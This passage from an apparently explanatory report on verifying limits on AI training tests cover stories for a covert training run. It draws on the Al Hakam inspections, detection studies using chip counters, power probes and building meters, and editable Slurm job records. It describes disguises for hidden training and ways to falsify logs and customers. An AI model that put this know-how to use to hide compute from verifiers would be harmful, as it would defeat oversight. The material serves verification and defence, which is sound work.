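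The claim is easier to test through money. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their calculations. At that price, 150 days on the example cluster would cost:

100,000 chips × 3,600 hours × $2 ≈ $720 million

A run on 22,000 of the chips would cost about $158 million. Prices vary with the chip and the contract, but the bill would be large at any plausible rate.

Suppose that one anonymous tenant rents the whole cluster. A legitimate cluster can have a single tenant, as Amazon's New Carlisle site does with Anthropic, and its technicians may not know who the customer is. But it would be odd if nobody in the finance department could name the customer, because the owner has to bill them. An honest owner might be protecting a government agency or a company that has not yet announced its product, and could give the name to the verifier in confidence.

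A dishonest owner could set up a front company to pay the bill. The verifier would then ask where that company got $720 million and what it received in return. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among their supplementary mechanisms and note that an owner could forge the documents, though this is harder when employees can report it. A state that controls both the cloud company and the front company could pass the same money back and forth between them. The front company would pay every invoice and auditors would find no gap, so the verifier would have to check whether the front company has staff, products or customers of its own.

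The owner could instead invent many small customers. For inference services, Baker and colleagues propose checking the identity of a small sample of the customers who claim to be small. The same kind of check would work for a cloud. If invented customers account for 22% of the chip-hours, and the verifier picks 20 customers at random in proportion to the chip-hours they use, the chance of picking no invented one is:

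0.78^20 ≈ 0.7%

That calculation assumes the verifier always recognizes an invented customer. If a check exposes one only half the time, the chance of finding none rises to 0.89^20, or about 10%.

### Scientific computing

Scientific computing explains the network and the long jobs better than inference does, since large simulations need both. It explains the cluster's size less well, because the owner would have to say why its scientists need nearly seven times the computing power of the Frontier supercomputer. Openly funded science also leaves public records, including applications for computing time, lists of approved projects, outside users and publications. A cluster without these could be doing classified work, such as simulating nuclear weapons, but a state that claims this would struggle to also claim that the cluster is for civilian work such as weather forecasting.

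Suppose a real national weather center buys 100,000 accelerators that are fast at 16-bit arithmetic but poor at the 64-bit (double-precision) arithmetic that simulations traditionally use. A covert trainer would choose such chips, but an honest forecaster might too, because neural networks can now predict the weather and some conventional models tolerate lower precision. The center may also have bought whatever was in stock. If it forecasts with neural networks, it will have trained models it can show, and if there was a shortage, the supplier's correspondence would mention it.

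Baker and colleagues consider how a verifier could handle non-AI work in a data center full of AI chips. The owner could avoid the problem by moving the work to ordinary processors, or by doing it with neural networks so that the verifier can treat it as an AI workload. If the owner does neither, the two sides could develop a procedure for checking that kind of program, perhaps modeled on those in which the verifier reruns parts of a declared training run. They could also classify the work as non-AI from its code, from how data moves between chips or from the cluster's architecture. If the work isn't sensitive, the verifier can use methods that don't protect confidentiality, which could mean reading the code and the results.

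Code inspection suits weather forecasting because forecasts are meant for publication, so a weather center that refuses inspection needs a good reason. Classified simulation is harder to verify, because the verifier can't read the code and the owner may object to any close measurement. Running classified simulations on ordinary processors instead of accelerators would protect the secrets and avoid a dispute over how the accelerators are used, though many simulations would run more slowly.

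For a few kinds of work, the output is enough to show that the computing was done. Baker and colleagues' main example is cryptocurrency mining. In currencies that use proof of work, miners try huge numbers of inputs to a mathematical function until one gives a result below a set target. Anyone can check a success with a single calculation, and because the target determines how many tries a success takes on average, a verifier can use the successes to estimate how much computing someone did. The estimate doesn't show which machines did it, so an owner might pay outside miners to do the work. A claim to be mining Bitcoin on AI accelerators would also be implausible, because specialized mining chips are far more efficient.

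A forecast or simulation doesn't prove that the center spent much computing on it. A verifier can score a forecast against the next day's weather, but the center could have copied an accurate forecast from a neighbor.

### Permitted AI work

An agreement might allow fine-tuning, small experiments or any training below a ceiling. An owner who declares such work can explain the chips, power, network, secrecy, long jobs and AI engineers on site. Under the halt that Scher considers, only small-scale work would remain as an excuse.

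This purpose also gives the verifier the most work. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who checks only a limit on AI development does not have to confirm every claim about other uses. The verifier only has to establish how much computing went to development and examine that part. If the whole cluster is declared as development, the verifier has to examine all of it.

Under a ceiling of 1e25 FLOP per model, the example cluster's 4.5e26 FLOP over 150 days would have to consist of at least 45 separate runs. The verifier should be able to count 45 or more models or records of failed runs, and find researchers who remember what each run was for. If the runs are really one run under 45 names, each after the first will start from the parameters the previous one ended with. The verifier can ask for the parameters from the start and end of each run and repeat a sample of the training between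 them.

Gaps in this evidence can have innocent explanations, since companies seldom publish internal research and researchers abandon many experiments within days. However, the owner can't protect a false story just by keeping information from outsiders, because people who work on site could contradict it. Baker and colleagues expect researchers and engineers on a declared project to be among those who could notice a false account of where a model came from.

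The table applies the comparison to the example cluster.

| Declared purpose | What it accounts for well | What it accounts for poorly | What else should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference service | Chips, power, some secrecy | Training-grade network, jobs that last weeks | Users, requests, income |
| Commercial cloud | Chips, power, secrecy, network, long jobs | A tenant whom nobody in the company can name | Customers and payments of about $720 million in 150 days |
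| Scientific computing | Power, network, long jobs | 100,000 chips, secrecy, chips poor at double precision | Allocations, outside users, publications |
| Permitted AI work | Chips, power, secrecy, network, long jobs | A handful of models from 150 days of work | Many separate runs, with their researchers and results |

Any of the four declared purposes would satisfy a technician or a neighbor, so the second premise of the argument for a successful cover story is easy to meet among unwitting staff. But a verifier can ask about the items in the last column. Arms inspectors have tested a cover story this way before, in a case with unusually full records.

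### The Al Hakam plant

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council barred Iraq from keeping biological weapons and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that it complied. Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons program, only a research effort with ten staff. It declared a site called Al Hakam as a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microorganisms such as yeast. Fermenters that grow yeast can also grow anthrax bacteria.

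According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history by the UN body that later took over the inspections, the first inspectors to visit Al Hakam in autumn 1991 already suspected that Iraq had planned it as the next stage of a weapons program. Its buildings were spread across three separate areas of a 3-by-6-kilometer site, an odd layout for a feed factory. The state's military industry commission ran it, though one would expect the agriculture ministry to do so. Iraq estimated that it needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of feed protein a year, about 400 times what the largest planned fermenter could produce, and the site's staff could not justify the project commercially.

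Iraq had answers for some of this. A United Nations report of April 1995 records that the plant's animal house had fine filters on both the incoming and the outgoing air, as a building for infectious experiments would. Iraq said the filters were there to stop animal diseases from spreading. When the inspectors asked for the ventilation plans of another building, Iraq said the relevant page was lost. Iraq had never publicly announced the project, although it claimed the plant would be one of the largest of its kind in the world. It had also falsified the certificate for an imported fermenter, naming a different site as its destination.

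The strongest evidence concerned a purchase that Iraq had declared for a different purpose, hospital tests. In 1988 an Iraqi agency imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted about 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

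Iraq called its bulk purchase of growth medium a one-time mistake, but it bought more in 1989 and 1990. The bulk purchase did not include the types hospitals use most. The medium also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals use packages of a kilogram or less because an opened package spoils quickly. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying its usual small quantities, including kilograms of two types. The import agency had bought 2¼ tons of those two types a few months earlier.

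Inspectors found about 22 tons of the medium in storage, and 17 tons were missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing medium to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the war along with all the paperwork. If so, Iraq had sent medium only to regions that had riots, and had not resupplied the looted hospitals although tons remained in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents but later admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the medium for weapons and used part of it.

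The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that Iraq gave up its cover story on 1 July 1995, when it admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam. It still denied putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programs for years, fled to Jordan in August, Iraq withdrew that denial and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It gave Al Hakam's output for 1990 as about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax. UNSCOM had not yet verified Iraq's figures.

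Iraq also admitted that year that the animal feed was a cover story. According to UNMOVIC, the story was meant to hide evidence of the weapons program, save the plant from destruction and preserve the know-how. To make it credible quickly, Iraq used results from an older pilot plant that had worked on animal feed. It then added biological fertilizer and pesticide to the plant's declared work. UNMOVIC thinks Iraq probably needed the pesticide claim because inspectors doubted the feed story. As part of the cover, several state companies designed and partly built new fermentation lines, and even in hindsight UNMOVIC found it hard to tell whether some of the plans were only deception or whether Iraq also meant to produce feed.

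UNSCOM's laboratory analysis of the pesticide seemed to decisively contradict the declared purpose. It found that the bacteria in the product lacked the gene for the toxin that kills insects, which would have made the product useless. UNMOVIC later suggested innocently that the strain may have been unstable and lost the gene during production, since one colony from the final product still had it. UNSCOM had not sampled the starting culture, so nobody could settle the question.

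The growth medium helped expose Iraq's cover story, but politics also affected the timing of Iraq's admission. In spring 1995 Iraq had offered to address the biological question if it saw a prospect of relief from sanctions. The missing 17 tons of medium showed that Iraq had left some activity out of its declarations, and the plant's odd features suggested where that activity had taken place. In May 1995 inspectors also found more than 400 kilograms of a growth medium at Al Hakam that was unsuitable for making feed.

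### Testing a cluster by its inputs

The owner of a cover factory controls its output and can make a little of the declared product for show. The inputs are harder to arrange, because the hidden activity determines what kind it needs and how much, and outside suppliers keep their own records. One potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a second air filtration system for Al Hakam, but Iraq denied it. A verifier could similarly compare a cluster owner's account with suppliers' records of accelerators, switches and storage. Baker and colleagues list data center suppliers' documents as a supplementary source, mainly for finding hidden sites.

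The comparison is weaker for what a cluster consumes. Different types of growth medium suit different uses, and the inspectors could weigh what remained. Training and inference run on the same chips and electricity, and neither consumes the chips. Baker and colleagues note that training data and algorithms have only a small physical footprint, so there is no stockpile to count. The closest equivalent to the missing 17 tons is chip-hours that the owner cannot account for. The example cluster has 360 million chip-hours in 150 days, but using them leaves no material to weigh, so the owner can claim that the chips were idle unless someone measured their use at the time.

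Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, see a more basic difference. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, so finding it settles the matter, whereas a cluster of GPUs can train medical models or cyberweapons, so the inspector has to judge what it is capable of. Al Hakam narrows that difference somewhat, because fermenters and growth medium have ordinary civilian uses, and UNSCOM drew its conclusion from quantities, types and packaging without needing to find anything illegal in itself.

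The inspectors in Iraq also had more access and far more time than inspectors are likely to get under an AI agreement. They could arrive without notice, had 16 cameras at Al Hakam and inspected it over 20 times between April and October 1995. The feed story began after the production it concealed, so they could still find the gap in the records. Nearly four years passed between their first doubts and Iraq's admission. The covert run in the example needs 150 days, after which its owner can copy the model and move it elsewhere.

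UNSCOM strongly suspected that when Iraq made its July 1995 admission, it had adjusted its new figures for agent production and growth medium use to make it seem that they explained the missing tons. A cluster owner who learns exactly how many chip-hours the verifier can't account for could do the same by inventing experiments of the right size. A verifier can make that harder by asking for the list of experiments before revealing how many chip-hours are unexplained.

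## How training shows in power and chip measurements

The third premise of the argument for a successful cover story is that measurements of the chips and their power use do not contradict the declared purpose. Whether an owner can get away with claiming that chips were idle depends partly on this premise. Three research teams tested it in 2026. One measured inside the chip, one on the cable that powers it, and one at the whole building's electricity supply. All three tried to classify workloads and to fool their own detectors.

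### The rhythm of a training run

The chips in a large training run all compute at once and then all wait for data. Computing draws much more power than waiting, so the cluster's electricity use rises and falls about once a second. Power also dips when all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this rhythm mathematically from published measurements. In their model, computing takes up 55–80% of each step, and power falls by about 30% while the chips synchronize. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that an accelerator draws a constant 250 watts plus up to 850 watts for its work. A 30% drop in the 850 watts is 255 watts, or 23% of the 1,100-watt total. If the example cluster of 100,000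 H100-equivalents splits its 100 MW the same way, its consumption would fall by 23 MW and recover every second.

Grid monitors have linked AI data centers to oscillations at about that frequency. A technician replacing cables would not notice the swing, but the engineers responsible for the site's power supply probably would, and they might ask why a chatbot service's power draw rises and falls so regularly.

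Inference lacks the shared rhythm of synchronized training. A server that generates text adds and removes requests at every step, so the steps vary, and new prompts cause short bursts at irregular times. Separate servers also don't wait for each other, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If 1,000 groups of chips fluctuate independently, their total fluctuation is only about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) that of one group, while their total power is 1,000 times as large. In synchronized training the swings add up in full, so a larger run is easier to see.

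Training also differs from inference within a single chip. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on them. Each training step ends with a parameter update, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. A sensitive probe detects the update as a brief drop in power.

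### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters that software can read without slowing the chip down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) uses nine of them, each read once a second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of utilization, the amount of memory in use, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. None of the nine reveals the model or its data, so an owner with trade secrets has less reason to object to monitoring.

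The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in total, on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, using at most eight GPUs at a time. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers tried to disguise 421 of them. Another 352 were inference, and the other 185 included simulations, video rendering, idle machines and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest, a classifier in which hundreds of decision trees vote, on 166 statistics calculated from each 30 seconds of readings. Other researchers had already tried to detect cryptocurrency mining with similar classifiers.

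The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.90% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When the researchers trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on a ninth, it was still over 99% accurate. Classifiers trained on only one type did much worse, and some trained on consumer cards were right less than half the time on data center GPUs, so a verifier would need examples from a wide range of hardware.

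The amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory, which some researchers use to classify programs, is not enough to identify training reliably. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that were not training, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Prompt processing, the first stage of answering a request, can come very close to training on this measure. Classifying work reliably therefore requires a record of how the readings change over time.

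The researchers then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. The original classifier, trained without disguised examples, missed some families almost entirely. After retraining, it detected every family it had been trained on. Its accuracy on families it had not been trained on averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including two families whose designers had studied the inner workings of an earlier version. Its lowest detection rate was 43%, on one of those two. The next lowest was 59%, on a family whose designers did not have that knowledge. It detected each of the four disguises for training on several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time. This result matters most for a covert frontier run, which has to use many GPUs.

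Rahman and Tajdari argue that the disguises that still work would cost too much at frontier scale, but their tests on eight GPUs cannot show whether that is true. They say they did not test inference for many simultaneous users, which is what the owner in the example claims to be running. They also did not test chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs.

These results all assume that the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. To rely on counters, a verifier would need hardware that protects the readings, signs them before sending them and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. The counters are more useful to an honest cloud company that suspects a customer,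 because the customer usually doesn't control the machine. They could also expose a dishonest company from within, because any engineer with access to routine monitoring data could run a published classifier on it. The owner would have to restrict that access or make sure nobody decided to check.

Monfared and colleagues propose another method for cases where a verifier can't trust a machine's own readings. The verifier sends the GPU small computing puzzles and times the answers. The GPU answers late if it is busy with other work or has moved the puzzle's data out of its fast memory to make room for that work. On an Nvidia T4, an older and weaker GPU, answers took longer when a small language model was running alongside the puzzles, and longer still with a larger one. The researchers describe these delays only as indicators. A delay doesn't show what a chip is doing, but it could refute an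 owner's claim that the chip is idle.

### A probe on the power cable

A verifier could avoid trusting the chip by measuring the electricity that flows into it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

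A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a slower probe would also work. The update at the end of each training step was the clearest sign of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but detection ranged from 48% to 88% for the fourth. Detection for that disguise rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that searches for the parameter update.

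The disguises also slowed training down. On the four models for which the researchers report the slowdown, disguised training processed 28% to 69% fewer tokens per second than ordinary fine-tuning. If the same slowdowns applied to the example, a 150-day run would take 209 to 489 days. A longer run gives the verifier more time to find it and staff more time to become suspicious.

The verifier in this scheme needs to trust only its own probes, but it needs physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site. Installing 100,000 probes would be a large project, but probing a random sample of chips would probably be enough if the verifier could move the probes without warning.

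A classifier may perform worse on someone else's recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from the same type of GPU. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training caught all three hidden runs of one difficult kind, but it also labeled all of the prompt processing as training. The one trained without such examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt processing but missed one of the hidden runs entirely. The two sets of recordings differed in sampling rate and filtering, so the errors may come partly from the equipment. A verifier would still have to recalibrate at each site.

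Kimpson therefore tried the reverse approach, in which the monitor learned what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. The data were 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 running a small model. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds of their start. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor also flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of training under five kinds of disguise. However, none of these disguises was adapted to the monitor, and they did not include the one that had done best in the two earlier studies.

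The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Nearly all of that time was idle, and less than half an hour was inference. Inference produced no false alarms, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something the owner did not declare. The alarm stayed on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The method suits an owner who can list everything the cluster does, and would be difficult to use in a commercial cloud with thousands of customers. It also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When the recordings lacked idle periods, the monitor raised the alarm during nearly all idle time, which would have alerted the verifier to a problem. However, the monitor missed hidden training, with no sign of a fault, when the recordings themselves contained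 training. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recording, repeat it over several days and check the monitor regularly by running known training on the chip.

### A meter for the whole building

The least intrusive option is to measure the electricity entering the building, but this would lose most of the detail that a probe picks up. Although a GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, its power supply reacts more slowly. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how engineers model data centers, puts the fastest change at the building level at roughly 50 milliseconds. The signature of the parameter update would mostly disappear, but a rhythm of one cycle a second is slow enough to remain.

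In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham studied how well a verifier could detect that rhythm. They had no recordings from a real data center, so they simulated one. In half of the simulations, a large training run used nine tenths of the computing, and in the other half, inference did. Small training and fine-tuning jobs always used the remaining tenth.

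The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The detector has to follow the drift. It borrows a method from sonar that physicists also use to search for gravitational waves. The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it calculates how prominent each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second is, as the logarithm of that frequency's power divided by the median. It then looks for the path through the 36 frames with the highest score:

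score = (total prominence along the path − number of frequency steps the path takes) ÷ 36

A path that follows a slowly drifting rhythm takes few frequency steps, each 1/16 of a cycle per second, and collects high prominence in every frame. With inference, the path has to jump between random peaks, and each jump lowers the score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

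With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the detector caught every simulated run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs without drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so an ordinary billing meter would not work.

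Researchers tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the detector caught at least 95% of the runs in 43 of them. Only one kind hid training most of the time. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but the verifier still caught 87% of the runs within a day. This disguise didn't slow the chips down, but it made the training less effective. In tests with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training for the disguise. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more, and the verifier caught every run that used it within six hours.

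If the 93% penalty held at frontier scale, the example cluster's 4.5e26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 2.3e26 FLOP of undisguised training, and the owner would need 290 days to match a 150-day undisguised run. Applying the penalty at that scale is a big assumption, because it comes from a model with only 30 million parameters.

The verifier needs to trust only its own meter, but the meter's position matters. Some data centers may install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the grid. A meter between that equipment and the chips would still pick up the rhythm of training.

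The detection rates are predictions because everything the meter measured was simulated. The model of training is based on published measurements, although nobody outside the companies can check it against a real building. The model of inference is weaker because the team built it from descriptions of how servers schedule requests and did not compare it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than the simulated version, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

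Some innocent loads have a regular rhythm. The team simulated a non-AI program that cycles like training, a chip's power controller, and inference requests arriving at fixed intervals. Three classifiers labeled nearly all of these as training. Bulk inference jobs and servers that only process prompts could have a similar effect. Electrical equipment can also oscillate independently of the chips. The utility Dominion recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours, and the owner of a data center confirmed that its backup power units had caused it. That frequency is far above the range the detector searches, but a verifier would need a list of such quirks for each site.

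The table compares the four detection studies.

| Study | Where it measured | Data | Training without a disguise | Hardest disguise | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in the chip | 1,404 real runs on up to 8 GPUs | 98.9% caught, 3.06% false alarms | 43% caught | The chip's readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one GPU | 1,610 real recordings | 97% accuracy across three classes | 48–88% caught, at least 98% with an added rule | Its own probe |
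| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Supply of the building | Simulated | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | 87% caught within a day | Its own meter |
| Kimpson | Power cable of one GPU | 23.4 hours of real recordings | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged, but no disguise adapted to the monitor | Its own probe and its recordings of declared work |

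### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a verifier applies the classifier of Rahman and Tajdari to a million workloads, and one in a thousand is covert training:

1,000 covert workloads × 98.90% ≈ 989 real alarms

999,000 innocent workloads × 3.06% ≈ 30,569 false alarms

989 ÷ (989 + 30,569) ≈ 3.1%

About 97 of every 100 alarms would come from innocent work. A verifier who treated each alarm as a violation would quickly lose the cooperation of honest owners. Constant monitoring makes this worse if every reading counts separately. If the 3.06% rate applies to each 30-second window, one chip doing innocent work would cause about 88 false alarms a day.

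Repeated observation helps if the verifier combines the results. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the workload is covert training by about 32, the ratio of the two detection rates (98.90 ÷ 3.06).

| Independent alarms for the same workload | Odds of covert training | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1,045 to 999 | 51% |
| 3 | 33,800 to 999 | 97% |

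This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is often false. A simulation that resembles training on Monday will probably still resemble it on Tuesday, so the second alarm adds little evidence. Repeating a measurement reduces random errors, but to rule out an innocent workload that looks like training, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence, such as a probe after the counters raise an alarm or a comparison of the power draw with the traffic from users.

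The chance of covert training after an alarm also depends on the starting odds. If a verifier already doubts the owner's account, perhaps because customers are missing, it might put the chance of covert training at 2%. A single alarm would then raise that to 40%.

In the study of building meters, the verifier combines five-minute windows in a way that limits false alarms however long it watches. Each window gets a value that averages no more than 1 when there is no covert training, and the verifier multiplies the values together as it goes. A window that scores higher than 99% of innocent windows gets a value of 5, and a typical innocent window gets about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, so five values of 5 in a row would be enough.

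In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method gave three false alarms. If one day-long observation in a thousand involved covert training with the best disguise, about 37% of the alarms would be real, compared with 3% for the chip counters. However long it ran, the test would not have caught 25 of the 200 best-disguised runs, because their windows looked hardly different from inference and the evidence did not accumulate on average.

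### What the measurements can contradict

The measurements are most useful for checking a claim that a cluster is running inference. An owner who says that all 100,000 chips answer chatbot requests has no ready explanation for a steady one-second cycle in the measurements, and the verifier can ask the owner to explain it. If the owner says that a group of servers only processes prompts, the verifier could inspect that group.

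A rhythm in power use proves much less when the owner declares one of the other purposes. Many simulations also alternate between computing and exchanging data, so a building meter might not distinguish a climate model from a language model in training. Probes and chip counters have a better chance of telling them apart, because the studies of both included non-AI work. A cloud company whose customers train permitted models, or an owner who declares small-scale training, would expect to see the rhythm, so in those cases the verifier has to find out how large the training is.

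A violation that uses only some of the chips is harder to detect than the headline results suggest. If 22,000 of the chips trained while the others served real users, only about a fifth of the load would show the training rhythm. The simulated building meter detected runs that made up only 20% of the AI load, but the rest was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose rhythms may have made detection easier. Nobody has published the same test with inference in place of those smaller jobs.

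The studies also concentrated on pretraining and fine-tuning. None tested whether a classifier could find the minority of chips that train during reinforcement learning while the rest generate text, so a verifier may have to rely on interconnect limits.

Total energy use is only a rough guide to how much computing a chip has done, because the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined how much hidden computing a power record could rule out. It found that one operation on an Nvidia A100 took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format.

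The researchers assumed that the declared work ran and that the meter was accurate. Even so, in the worst case the record was consistent with hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because some formats run faster than others. They also found a practical way to hide work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. If the verifier could rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, the 1.16 limit fell to 0.059.

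At peak speed, the example cluster could carry out about 1.3e27 operations in 150 days. Even the tightest limit based on measurements would leave room for 7.6e25 operations, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about a sixth of its estimate for Grok-3. The measurements come from single GPUs, and a full cluster, with its cooling and networks, could be harder to measure precisely. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power alone only weakly limits computing. If an agreement permits training below a ceiling, the verifier needs either the owner's cooperation in rerunning declared work or records of which jobs ran and for how long.

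## What job schedulers and usage accounts record

The argument's fourth premise is that the owner can make the scheduling logs, usage accounts and invoices agree with the declared purpose. A power meter shows only how the chips behaved. Job records show who requested the chips, which project the hours were assigned to and how long the work ran. But users type in part of each record, and administrators can edit more of it.

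### How a shared cluster assigns work

Hundreds of people may want to use a supercomputer on the same day, so a program called a scheduler decides whose work runs next. A user submits a job, which specifies the number of servers, or nodes, needed, for how long, and the commands to run. The scheduler keeps the job in a queue until enough nodes are free, starts it, stops it if its time runs out, and records it in a log. Many supercomputers use Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains.

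SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes how Slurm connects each job to a person and a project. Administrators create accounts, each with a description and an organization, and can nest them, for example by placing chemistry and physics under science. They attach users to these accounts. If the center enforces these links, Slurm rejects jobs that users submit under an account they don't belong to. Nodes belong to partitions, which work as separate queues with their own limits. A job's priority determines its place in the queue, and a reservation sets nodes aside for a particular account or user for a fixed period.

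Many centers limit jobs to a day or two, so for a long covert run on such a machine, somebody would have to lift the limit or submit a long chain of jobs that each continue from the last checkpoint. To hold 2,000 GPUs for months, the project would also need a reservation or a very high priority. These usually have to be granted by administrators, who would want a reason.

A chatbot service runs continuously instead of waiting in a queue, so inference clusters often use software other than batch schedulers. Run:ai, a commercial scheduler from Nvidia, handles both training jobs and continuous services.

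### One job's record

SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that displays Slurm's job records, lists more than a hundred fields. The table shows the most useful ones, with invented entries for a 24-hour job on 2,000 GPUs that its user has labeled an ocean simulation. The energy figure assumes 1 kilowatt per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the node.

| Field | Entry for the example job | Where the entry comes from |
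|---|---|---|
| Job name | ocean_model | The user types it |
| Account | climate | The user picks from the accounts open to them |
| Workload characterization key | simulation | The user picks a free-form label for grouping jobs |
| Comment | spring forecast | The user types it, and Slurm keeps it only if the center has turned that on |
| Submit line | The full command that started the job | Slurm copies what the user typed |
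| Allocated resources | 2,000 GPUs, with processors and memory | The scheduler |
| Elapsed time | 24 hours | The scheduler |
| Consumed energy | 173 gigajoules (48 megawatt-hours) | Readings from each node |
| Disk writes | Bytes written, as an average and a maximum per task | The operating system |
| Exit code | 0, meaning no error | The job's own script |
| Restarts and failed node | None | The scheduler |

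Slurm doesn't check the first four entries against what the program does, so a technician who looks up the job sees it listed as an ocean simulation. The submit line is more informative, but it may contain little more than a script's name. Slurm can also store the script and the job's settings if administrators turn on those options. A verifier could ask for both records for every job above a certain size.

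Some entries can change later. Users and administrators can rewrite comments, and SchedMD warns that account coordinators, who manage accounts on the center's behalf, should be trusted people, partly because they can reassign jobs to other accounts. A verifier who wants to see the original record needs a copy made when the job ran.

The measured entries have gaps too. According to SchedMD, some systems collect incomplete data, and Slurm then displays a zero, so a job with zero energy use may have run on nodes without working sensors. The energy figure is also accurate only when the job had its nodes to itself. When Slurm restarts a job, it keeps the job number but resets the submission time, and by default it displays only the latest run. An inspector who doesn't ask for the earlier runs could mistake a job that has restarted forty times for a new one.

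Centers can also set Slurm to delete job records after a chosen period, such as a year, with or without archiving them, or turn off job records altogether. An agreement could specify what centers have to keep and for how long. Giving the verifier regular copies would be better still, because the owner controls the database.

### Why most staff see only a label

Run:ai sorts workloads into categories, which administrators see on an overview dashboard. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* explains that each type of workload has a default category, such as building, training or deploying a model. The category therefore depends on the type of job the user submitted, not on what the chips did. Administrators can also change which category a type belongs to. They may have good reasons to do so, but a verifier who sees no training on the dashboard should ask for the current mapping and the underlying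 workload types.

Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a dashboard that assigns each GPU to one of 12 categories based on its hardware counters, regardless of what the user declared. A GPU counts as "tensor-heavy" if its tensor cores, the units for AI arithmetic, are busy at least 50% of the time and its main computing units at least 60%. Scientific work in double precision has its own category, so a tensor-heavy label would contradict a claim that the ocean simulation uses double precision. It would not contradict a claim of inference, because the category covers both training and large-scale inference. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 draw finer distinctions.

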